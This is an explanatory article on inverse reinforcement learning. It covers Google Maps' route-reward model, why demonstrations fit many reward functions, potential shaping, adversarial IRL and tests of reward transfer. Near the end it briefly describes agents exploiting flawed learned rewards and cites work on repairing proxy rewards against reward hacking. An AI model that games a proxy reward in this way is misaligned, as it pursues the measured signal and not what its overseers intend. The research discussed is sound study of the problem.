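A reusable reward has been useful at a large scale in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states, one for each road segment, and infers a reward from the recorded trips of people navigating with the app. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that the reward model has 360 million parameters.

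The evaluation measured how often the system's suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took. Compared with Google's existing, carefully tuned method, the match rate rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters. These are relative gains; for driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to about 50%.

Much of the gain came from allowing a more complicated reward. In tests on a smaller set of cities, the existing method matched 42.7% of driving trips. The researchers' IRL algorithm matched 45.5% with a simple linear reward and 50.3% with a reward that combined a neural network and a sparse linear part. Maximum entropy IRL reached 50.1% with the same combined reward, so the choice between these two algorithms made little difference to accuracy.

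A match rate is also an imperfect measure of what people want. The trips came from people with navigation switched on, and many of them were presumably following routes the old method had suggested. That probably made the old method look better than it was.

The project learned a reward because every trip has a different destination. A policy would need to specify the best turn from each road segment for every possible destination, which would make a full table 200 million times as large. The reward for using a segment is the same for every trip, except that the destination needs a special rule. Google can therefore calculate each segment's reward once, store the results and run a fast route search for each request. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* rejects GAIL and similar methods partly for this reason, and notes that GAIL's training can be unstable.

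This is good evidence that a learned reward can be reused when the goal moves, but a new destination is a mild change because the roads stay the same. The system also trains a separate reward model for each region to capture local preferences. Barnes gives an example from Nottingham, where the old system avoided a road because it had a large gate. Drivers used the road regularly because the gate was almost never closed, and the new system learned to put a large positive reward on that segment. The correction helps every trip through that part of Nottingham, but it doesn't help the system handle gates in other places, such as Leeds.

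### The costs of inference

IRL spares the designer the job of choosing weights, but its first drawback is that it needs demonstrations. These are easy to collect where people already do the task in front of a sensor, and Gleave and Toyer mention that carmakers can learn from their customers' driving. Even then the data need cleaning. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their taxi trips because they were too short or noisy, or because they went round in circles. For a task that few people can do, each demonstration takes up a specialist's time. Arora and Doshi add that larger problems usually need more demonstrations to cover the same proportion of situations.

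Somebody usually has to choose the features, as with a hand-written reward. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known project in which a helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot, using a reward with 24 features. If the list leaves out something the expert cares about, the method will attribute its effect to whatever feature tends to occur with it. Suppose taxi drivers avoid motorways because of the tolls, but the data don't record tolls. The inferred reward will then penalise motorways, which will be wrong in a city where they are free. Neural networks can learn new ways to combine features, but only from the information they are given. Google's engineers still had to provide each segment's travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

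Most methods also need an accurate model of the dynamics. Without an accurate estimate of how often a robot's motors slip, a learner may treat a slip as the expert's choice. Komanduru and Honorio give a guarantee for learners that estimate the dynamics from data. The number of samples it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and grows further when the expert's actions are only slightly better than the alternatives.

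Repeated planning usually takes the most computation. To judge a candidate reward, the learner has to solve the whole MDP to work out how an expert with that reward would behave. It then adjusts the reward and solves the MDP again. Google's researchers reduced this computation by dividing the map into regions, compressing the road network and simplifying the planning. Their algorithm considers the full range of choices only near the route the traveller took, and beyond that it assumes that everyone follows the single best route. According to Barnes, this made training 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

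Designing a reward by trial and error also involves replanning after each change, but far fewer times. The experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty tried about four each, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ran for 30 rounds to learn each driving style. Those rounds used a computer's time instead of an expert's, although a person still had to review the resulting policies and choose one.

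## Why the same demonstrations fit many reward functions

The all-zero reward is not the only one that makes every policy optimal. If the commuter gets 1 for every step, wherever she is and whatever she does, her total with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10 on any route. Any other constant works too, as long as the process lasts equally long under every policy. (If arriving home ended it, a reward of 1 per step would favour the slowest route and −1 the fastest.)

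An observer can exclude constant reward functions by requiring the expert's policy to earn more reward than the alternatives, but many other reward functions still fit the demonstrations. Some differ from the true reward only in scale, and doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment. Others match the true reward where the observer watched the expert but differ from it elsewhere.

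### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward never affect the optimal policy. Their main answer was potential shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any number at all. The shaped reward for going from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel along any trajectory. Without discounting, three steps through states A, B, C and D add Φ(B) − Φ(A), then Φ(C) − Φ(B), then Φ(D) − Φ(C), which sum to Φ(D) − Φ(A). In an endless discounted process, the final term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(A). Every policy that starts in A therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

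This argument holds under any dynamics. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Ng and colleagues wrote for designers who want to give an agent hints. Potential shaping stops a robot from collecting points by going round in circles. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the robot loses the points it gained by approaching the goal when it moves away again. They traced some well-known faults in shaped rewards to added rewards that did not come from a potential, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

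By the theorem, R and R′ have the same optimal policies in every environment, so demonstrations from an optimal expert cannot distinguish them. This ambiguity does not affect transfer if the learner keeps R′ in the form above, because a planner can then use either reward. It becomes a problem when the learner stores a shaped reward in a form that no longer refers to the next state.

### One free number per state

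Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of rewards that fit an entropy-regularised expert. They assumed the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, how random the expert's choices are, and the exact probability of each action in each state.

The expert's choices follow the formula from maximum causal entropy IRL, with a number λ that sets how random they are:

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

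Writing Q(s, a) as the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, then taking logarithms and rearranging, gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. According to Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1, the observed policy does not restrict V. If any function v is substituted for V, the formula gives exactly one reward for which the observed policy is optimal and v is the value function.

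This needs a proof because the reward normally determines the value function. Let g be the difference between v and the value function of the reward built from v. Substituting that reward into the smoothed Bellman equation shows that g is at least γm in every state, where m is the smallest value of g. In the state where g equals m, this gives m ≥ γm, and since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative. The same argument shows that the largest value of g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, and v is the value function of that reward.

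Counting the unknowns also shows that demonstrations don't determine a unique reward function. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k values. The expert's action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent values, which leaves one free number per state. In a grid with 16,384 cells and four actions, an observer with perfect data has 49,152 independent values from which to infer 65,536 rewards.

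More demonstrations from the same environment cannot resolve this ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the expert's behaviour is insensitive to some changes in the reward. Shaping the reward does not change the behaviour at all, so no number of trajectories can reveal whether the reward has been shaped. Trajectories also cannot reveal changes to rewards in states the expert can't reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result from finite lists of states to continuous ones, such as positions and speeds. Economists had met the problem earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the theorem to both Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues.

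Setting v to zero everywhere gives an especially unhelpful solution, R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), in which each action's reward is λ times the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. With this reward, every state has a value of zero under any dynamics, so an entropy-regularised planner always reproduces the expert's old action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that IRL restricted to rewards of this kind is equivalent to behaviour cloning, even with a limited number of demonstrations.

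### A reward that keeps the traveller at the closed bridge

The traveller with two roads to town shows the harm. The bridge takes her two steps and the detour four, each step costs 1, and arrival gives 10. Suppose a learner has picked the old value function as its potential: 8 at the start, 9 on the bridge, then 7, 8 and 9 along the detour, and 0 in the town. The shaped rewards, still without discounting, are

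- −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 for trying the bridge
- −1 + 7 − 8 = −2 for entering the detour
- 0 for every later step on either road, including the last, which is −1 + 10 + 0 − 9.

These numbers are the advantages under the true reward, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one available in that state. They fit the traveller's behaviour, since she takes the bridge and 0 is greater than −2. They would also fit an entropy-regularised traveller. With λ = 1, she takes the bridge on 88% of trips under both the true reward, where the roads are worth 8 and 6, and this one, where they are worth 0 and −2.

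Then the bridge closes, and anyone who tries it stays at the start. What happens next depends on how the learner stored the reward.

| Reward | Bridge while open | Detour | Ten attempts at the closed bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| Shaping recomputed from the actual next state | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| Old advantage, stored for each state and action | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A planner that uses the stored advantages as its reward scores another attempt at the bridge as 0 and the detour as −2, so it keeps trying the bridge forever. It behaves exactly as a clone would, even though its new map is accurate and its reward explained every demonstration.

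If the learner instead keeps the potentials and recomputes the shaping, a failed attempt gives −1 + 8 − 8 = −1, because the traveller has not moved. Every trip that ends in the town scores 8 less than its true total. The detour scores −2 instead of 6, and one failed attempt followed by the detour scores −3 instead of 5. The planner therefore correctly takes the detour at once.

The stored 0 for trying the bridge combines a cost of 1 for the step with a gain of 1 for moving from a state worth 8 to one worth 9. After the closure the gain no longer happens, but the stored number still includes it. In general, the error for each action is

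γ × (average potential of the next state under the old dynamics − the same average under the new dynamics)

which is 9 − 8 = 1 for each attempt on the bridge. This exactly cancels the cost of the step, so waiting at the barrier looks free.

A preference for simple rewards makes the problem worse. The map has six state-action pairs. The true reward is non-zero for all six, while the stored advantage is non-zero for only one. A learner that favours rewards with many zeros, as Ng and Russell's penalty does, would choose the stored advantage over the true reward.

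### New dynamics and new discount factors

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how general this failure is. It lets the reward depend on the next state as well as the state and action, which exposes a further ambiguity called S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several states, raising the reward for reaching some of them and lowering it for others can leave the average unchanged. If an action never leads to a particular state, the reward for that transition can be any number. Before the closure, the transition "try the bridge and stay at the start" could not happen, so no demonstration could have shown whether its reward was −1, the true value, or 0, the value given by the stored advantage.

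Two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised expert if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither change affects the ranking of any two policies in the original environment, so any reward that fits the demonstrations works equally well there.

An expert who never makes a mistake reveals less about the reward function than one who sometimes does. If the traveller always takes the bridge, an observer learns only that the bridge is better than the detour. If she takes the detour on 12% of trips, and the observer knows that λ = 1, the observer can infer that the bridge's value is higher by about 2. Skalse and Abate show that, in all but the smallest problems, optimal behaviour determines which policies are best but not how the others rank. This ranking matters when an agent can't find the best policy and must choose among imperfect ones.

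The guarantees no longer hold when the dynamics change. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, some pair of rewards that both fit the demonstrations will rank policies in nearly opposite orders in the new environment. This is true for optimal experts and for the usual models of noisy ones.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves one cell right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other three directions work the same way, and the grid wraps around at its edges. Two rewards with the properties they describe are easy to construct.

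| Where the robot ends up | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 on average under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward B. Under both rewards, trying to go left earns −1 and trying to go up or down earns 0, so an expert behaves the same way with either one. If the floor is dry, the robot always goes where it intends, and it should go right under A but left under B.

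The theorem also covers tiny changes, but only with extreme rewards. Suppose the chance of going straight rises only from 33.3% to 34%. A reward function could reverse the robot's preference by giving −199 for ending up straight right and 101 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs swapped on the left. Trying to go right still averages 1 on the original floor, but it averages −1 on the new one. A learner that caps the size of each reward would exclude these rewards.

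Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a traveller can go straight to town, which is worth 0, or stop on the way at a café, which gives a reward of 1 for arriving. Now add 90 to the reward for reaching the café and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and the café is still worth 1. With γ = 0.95 they add up to 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5, so the café is worth −4 and a planner avoids it. The changes are an example of potential shaping, with a potential of 100 at the café, and shaping preserves the best policy only for the discount factor used to construct it.

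Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. They found the result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one an agent used.

These theorems describe the worst reward that fits the data, and an actual algorithm might return a much better one. Skalse and Abate sketch a more favourable case, in which the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards. Their argument works only if all the simple rewards that fit the data are close to the true one. On the two-road map, some are not, and reward values no larger than 2 are enough to cause the damage there.

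### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Without that knowledge the ambiguity is far greater, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

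Many pairs produce the same policy. Here are four for the commuter.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To get home quickly | Chooses the best action |
| To stay away from home as long as possible | Chooses the worst action for her own aims |
| To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | Looks only at the immediate reward |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

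Watching her in more environments does not solve this. When the roadworks start and she switches to the ring road, somebody who wants to stay out and always chooses the worst action for that aim would switch too. In every environment, the pair in the table's second row predicts her behaviour as well as the pair in the first. The harm comes from giving the second pair's reward to a competent planner, which would then choose the actions that best keep her from getting home.

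Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann use, that an agent that knows nothing about the true reward always risks at least half of the greatest possible loss. Suppose the agent has two options, each worth anything from −1 to 1. If it picks one, that option may be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1, and no other method does better.

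Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many fit, fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that generates the commuter's policy must contain roughly the information in that policy. A short program can turn the policy into one of the useless pairs, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to every other, so the useless pairs are among the simplest possible.

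One can also take a sensible pair of reward and planner and put a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behavior stays the same. The new program is only slightly longer, so an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether the commuter likes being at home or hates it.

A sensible pair, by contrast, is probably complicated, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of each such effect.

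The result about reversed signs is proven, apart from some freedom in the choice of programming language. The claim that every sensible pair is much more complicated is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The sign result is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify the right reward function. It does not show that IRL fails in practice, because practical methods assume a particular planner instead of considering every possible one.

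### When the model of the expert is wrong

Inference methods usually assume some version of a planner that chooses well but makes random mistakes. But people's mistakes often follow a pattern, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes distort the inference.

Suppose the traveller wrongly believes that the bridge is closed and takes the detour ten days in a row. A learner whose model has the bridge open, with λ = 1, assigns a 12% probability to the detour on each trip if she wants to arrive quickly. The probability of ten detours in a row would be less than one in a billion. If the detour were worth 2 more to her than the bridge, the probability would be about 28%. The learner therefore infers that she likes the detour, and further days of the same mistake strengthen that inference. A planner using this reward would send her by the detour even after she had found out that the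 bridge was open.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind each standard model can tolerate. Besides the optimal and entropy-regularised experts, they consider a Boltzmann-rational expert, who also favours better actions but judges each one as if all her later choices would be perfect.

| Model that the learner assumes | Errors that still leave the best policy correct | Errors that still leave the whole ranking of policies correct |
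|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong level of randomness |
| Entropy-regularised | Some, with no simple description | A wrong level of randomness |

The Boltzmann-rational model does best. It allows the expert almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as she makes each mistake less often than she does the right thing. The traveller with the false belief fails this condition because she takes the worse road every time.

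AIhub reports that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate later found that, however small the error in either one, they could not guarantee an inferred reward closer to the true reward than half the maximum distance on their scale.

Skalse and Abate proved something similar about small errors in the observed policy. If the traveller takes the bridge on 50.1% of trips, she likes it very slightly more than the detour. An observer who misjudges the figure as 49.9% will infer the opposite preference. After rescaling, the two rewards are as different as two rewards can be. They note that their proof relies on experts who are almost indifferent, and they expect such cases to be rare. The traveller would also lose very little if a planner got this preference wrong.

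Other evidence is more encouraging. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who used several models of human bias from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate one reduced them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that its guarantees still hold when the model of the expert is wrong, with an extra error proportional to how much reward the expert loses through her mistakes.

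The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. The more optimistic guarantee concerns the reward lost by the resulting policy. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the weights, and that the demonstrations come from suitable environments. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including rewards so large that a tiny error in the dynamics matters.

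### Stronger assumptions and other data

Researchers can narrow the choice of reward function either by assuming more about the reward or the expert, or by collecting data that one environment cannot supply. Restricting the form of the reward and observing the expert in several environments can both address the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, under conditions that depend on the dynamics. Otherwise the learner needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that there is no general agreement on one.

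The best choice of reward depends on its use. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proves that choosing deliberately can work better than picking arbitrarily among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and that the best choice need not be one of them. Any fitting reward will do for the commuter's own route under the old conditions, but for a city with unfamiliar roads, it may be safer to choose a reward that performs tolerably whichever fitting reward is correct.

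Inferring what someone wants when they may plan badly requires assumptions about that person. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they specify what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it, and observation alone cannot supply them. They saw "no reason for despair". People judge one another's aims and errors all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. For example, almost anyone who saw the commuter go home would assume she wanted to get there.

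Some researchers build known biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues, for example, modelled people who overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Others try to learn the planner from data. An observer could watch the traveller on errands whose purpose is known, learn what mistakes she tends to make, and use that to interpret trips whose purpose is unknown. This assumes she makes the same kinds of mistake on both. Shah and colleagues tested a method that learns the planner and the reward in separate steps, but they had significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

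An observer could also ask the traveller why she took the detour. If she says the bridge is closed, the observer can correct an error that ten more days of watching would have strengthened. Her answers about what she values are less dependable, because people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

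## Restricting the form of the reward so that it transfers

The stored advantages that kept the traveller at the closed bridge assigned two different rewards to actions in the start state, 0 for trying the bridge and −2 for entering the detour. A state-only reward has one value for that state, whatever she does there, so a learner limited to such rewards could not have returned those advantages. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) built this restriction into an algorithm called adversarial IRL. Many later methods for reward transfer extend it or use it as a comparison.

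### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. They state two theorems for the case where the true reward depends only on the state. First, if the training environment meets a condition called decomposability, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy there is disentangled from all dynamics and differs from the true reward only by a constant. Second, any reward that is disentangled from all dynamics must be state-only.

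Their argument for the converse uses a robot that shuttles between a hub and two rooms. Each visit to room A earns 1 and each visit to room B loses 1. An observer could instead assign 1 to the button that leads to A and −1 to the button that leads to B, and the robot would behave the same way. If an electrician then swaps the wires, a robot that follows the button rewards keeps pressing the button that used to lead to A, so it enters B and loses 1 on every trip.

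This shows that a reward attached to an action can fail to transfer, but the theorem also rules out every reward that depends on the next state, which is too strict. Potential shaping depends on the next state and still transfers if the planner recomputes it, as in the closed-bridge example. A state-only reward is therefore safe for transfer, but other forms can transfer too.

### Which environments reveal the reward

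Even among state-only rewards, several may fit the same behaviour. Suppose a robot on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, so that it alternates between black and white. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward of every black square and subtract 10 from the reward of every white one. On a route that starts on black, each added 9 is followed by a discounted loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the total does not change. On a route that starts on white, the total always falls by 10. All routes from the same square therefore change by the same amount, and the robot behaves as before. But if it later gains the ability to stand still, it may stay on a black square to collect the extra 9 at every step. Cao and colleagues use the same method to construct equivalent rewards for any environment that cycles through groups of states in a fixed order.

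Decomposability excludes such cases. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition holds if chains of these links connect all the states. On the chessboard, a square leads only to squares of the other colour, so no chain connects black to white. If the robot could also stay where it is, each square would lead to itself as well as to its neighbours, which would link the two colours.

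A state-only reward for the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it cancels out when she compares actions, as it did for the commuter at the office. Under deterministic dynamics, her preference between two actions therefore shows only how she compares the two states they lead to. The observer can add up these comparisons along a chain of links to work out the value of every state, up to a constant, and then use the Bellman equation to calculate the rewards.

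The traveller's map fails this test. Her only choice is at the start, and it shows that the first stage of the detour is worth 2 less than the bridge. A state-only reward of −2 for that stage and 0 everywhere else explains her behaviour perfectly. Once the bridge closes, a planner with this reward can wait at the barrier and receive 0 or take the detour and lose 2, so it waits forever. Restricting the reward to states therefore does not solve the original problem by itself.

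If the traveller could pause anywhere along the way and sometimes did, the observer would learn from her pauses that time spent at the start has a negative reward, and the planner would then take the detour. For an entropy-regularised traveller with λ = 1 and no discounting, the reward of a state equals the logarithm of the probability that she pauses there. She pauses 37% of the time if the reward per step is −1, and 61% of the time if it is −0.5.

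### The algorithm

Fu and colleagues kept GAIL's contest between a policy and a classifier (the discriminator) but gave the classifier a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and π is the current policy's probability of taking the action. Since π is already known, training changes only f.

Suppose the expert takes the bridge on 90% of trips and the ring road on 10%. When the policy matches her, D is 0.5 for both roads, just as in GAIL. But D can equal 0.5 only if exp f equals π, so f must be log 0.9 = −0.11 for the bridge and log 0.1 = −2.30 for the ring road. So f still shows that the expert prefers the bridge, even though the classifier's output no longer does.

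These values of f are advantages, so storing them for each state and action would repeat the fault that kept the traveller at the bridge. The algorithm therefore splits f into two parts that it trains together:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward the learner will keep, and the terms in h have the form of potential shaping. Under deterministic dynamics, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V the value function. The two expressions match if g equals r and h equals V. Since g does not depend on where the agent goes next, h must account for the value of the next state. In the traveller's case, the −2 for entering the detour would split into −1 for the step and −1 for moving from a state worth 8 to one worth 7. Decomposability guarantees that this split is unique up to constants.

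Training repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust g and h so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Compute the policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π.
4. Improve the policy on this reward by reinforcement learning.

After training, the designer keeps g and can discard h and the policy. The method needs no model of the dynamics, because the policy learns by acting in the environment or a simulator.

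### Tests in altered environments

The demonstrations in Fu and colleagues' experiments came from programs trained on a true reward that the learners were not given. The simplest tests used random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which the agent earned 1 for acting in one particular state. Adversarial IRL recovered this reward when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, the method returned something close to the advantages. The researchers then changed the transition probabilities. The state-only reward still led to the best possible policy, while the state-action reward led to one only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

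Two harder tests used simulated physics. In the maze test, a point had to reach a goal by going left around a wall, and the researchers then changed the maze so that the only way around was to the right. In the other test, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run, and then had to do so with two of its legs shrunken and disabled. The table gives average scores over five runs in the altered environments.

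| What the agent used | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the state-action reward, the point followed its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored well under half of what it did with the true reward. With the other methods, it did not move forwards at all. GAN-GCL, an earlier method that judges whole trajectories at once, failed in both tests even with a state-only reward, so the restriction helps only if the algorithm already learns well.

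Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists four conditions that the recovery result depends on: a state-only true reward, deterministic dynamics, links between all the states, and training that reaches its exact equilibrium. A real application may violate any of them.

### When actions have a cost of their own

A state-only reward cannot penalize effort. Suppose a courier can run to the next shop in one step or walk there in two, passing a halfway point. Each step has a reward of −1 and running adds another −3, so running is worth −4 and walking −2. With λ = 1, she walks 88% of the time. An observer explaining this using states alone will conclude that she values being at the halfway point, since a reward of 2 there predicts her choices exactly. A planner given this reward and able to stop on the way would stay at the halfway point forever.

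If the courier had been able to stop during the demonstrations, no state-only reward would fit them, because her preference for walking would imply a positive reward at the halfway point and her willingness to move on would imply a negative one. The algorithm would return some compromise, but the designer could at least tell from the poor fit that something was missing.

The designer can sometimes move the penalty into the state, for example by adding the courier's tiredness or a robot's battery level. Economists have another solution, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar. It uses an anchor action, whose reward the observer already knows in every state. These known rewards supply one number per state, exactly as many as the demonstrations leave undetermined. If the observer knows that each step of walking has a reward of −1, then walking to the shop is worth −2, and the courier's 88% preference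 for walking implies that running is worth −4.

The restriction can also reduce performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Fu and colleagues' algorithm scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811. The loss was much smaller on three other tasks. It may be larger on HalfCheetah because that task's reward depends partly on the robot's actions, at least in the version described in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023).

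*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) points out that the best settings for imitation and for transfer differ. Arnob's own variant imitated the expert best with a state-only reward, but that comparison used one task and one random seed.

### Random dynamics

Deterministic dynamics matter more than the wording of the first theorem suggests. The theorem allows random dynamics and counts two states as linked if one step could lead to either. In a random environment, a single action can lead to either state, so the expert's choice of that action is weak evidence of which one it prefers.

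Suppose a robot has two buttons, and each sends it to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. The two rooms are linked, so the environment is decomposable. But because the buttons do the same thing, an entropy-regularised expert presses them equally often whichever room is rewarded. A reward for being in the hall therefore fits the expert's behaviour as well as a reward for being in the kitchen, but the two would lead to different behaviour if someone repaired the buttons so that each led to a different room. Cao and colleagues also argued that the decomposability condition is imprecisely stated and, on some readings, insufficient, and they proposed a replacement.

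Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the opposite complaint, that decomposability is too restrictive and hard to check. Their alternative uses a matrix P, which holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. For n states, they require

rank(P − I) = n − 1

where I is the identity matrix. In plain terms, the expert's policy must not have two separate regions that it can never leave.

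Designers seldom know P, so Zhang and colleagues asked how often a random matrix would meet the condition. They drew each state's transition probabilities at random and analyzed the resulting matrices with random matrix theory. As the number of states grows, P − I almost always has the required rank, and by a wide margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result, and adding one or two barriers to the environment did not change it. They concluded that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training, not from the design of adversarial IRL.

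The rank condition is too weak to support that conclusion. The robot with two identical buttons meets it, since every entry of P is one half and P − I therefore has rank 1, which is n − 1 for two states. Yet an observer learns nothing about the robot's reward from its behaviour. P averages over the expert's actions, which removes the differences between actions that an observer needs. The random model also describes most physical environments poorly, because it lets almost any state lead directly to almost any other, whereas a robot in a maze can move only to nearby positions.

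### Training a fresh agent

A learned reward can fail to train a new agent even if the environment stays the same. During training, the reward only has to correct the current policy's mistakes. Fu and colleagues noticed that it can lose the signals it gave to earlier, less skilled policies, which makes the final reward hard for a new agent to learn from. To reduce this problem, they trained the classifier on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds as well as the latest one.

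McKinney and colleagues tested the problem directly by freezing each learned reward, training a new agent on it from scratch, and scoring that agent with the true reward. They learned the rewards from a program's comparisons between pairs of short clips, not from demonstrations.

In the HalfCheetah experiments, the original agent trained for different lengths of time between rounds of comparisons, while the total number of comparisons stayed the same. Longer training improved the original agent's performance but worsened that of the new agents. This is probably because a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with.

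A second experiment used two rooms joined by a small doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and the neural network sometimes gave an outside state a high reward by accident. Some new agents went to that state and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward models fixed this, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The reward models were already state-only, so the restriction does not protect against errors in states the data do not cover.

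These results concern preference learning, and some IRL methods have done better. McKinney and colleagues report that new agents matched the expert when trained on rewards from *f-IRL* (2020), another method that learns state-only rewards.

Results for adversarial IRL depend on the training algorithm. Arnob combined adversarial IRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less data because it reuses old experience. Arnob could not retrain the disabled ant with the resulting reward and got erratic results in the maze. Arnob suspected that the proportions of the ant's altered body caused the failure.

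Zhang and colleagues instead blame the old experience, arguing that reweighting it to suit the current policy adds noise that spoils the reward. They learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only the current policy's actions, and then trained the new agent with SAC. In five tests, three in altered mazes (two in the same maze) and two with altered ants, this agent did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, while the combinations that learned the reward with SAC did badly. These results support their explanation better than the matrix result does, although all five tests are variations on Fu and colleagues' original two.

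*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct imperfect proxy rewards. New agents generally learned well from the corrected rewards, but it was safest to train each agent for as many steps as the correction process had used. The true reward would need no such limit, since optimising it further cannot make the best policy worse.

### Learning what environments have in common

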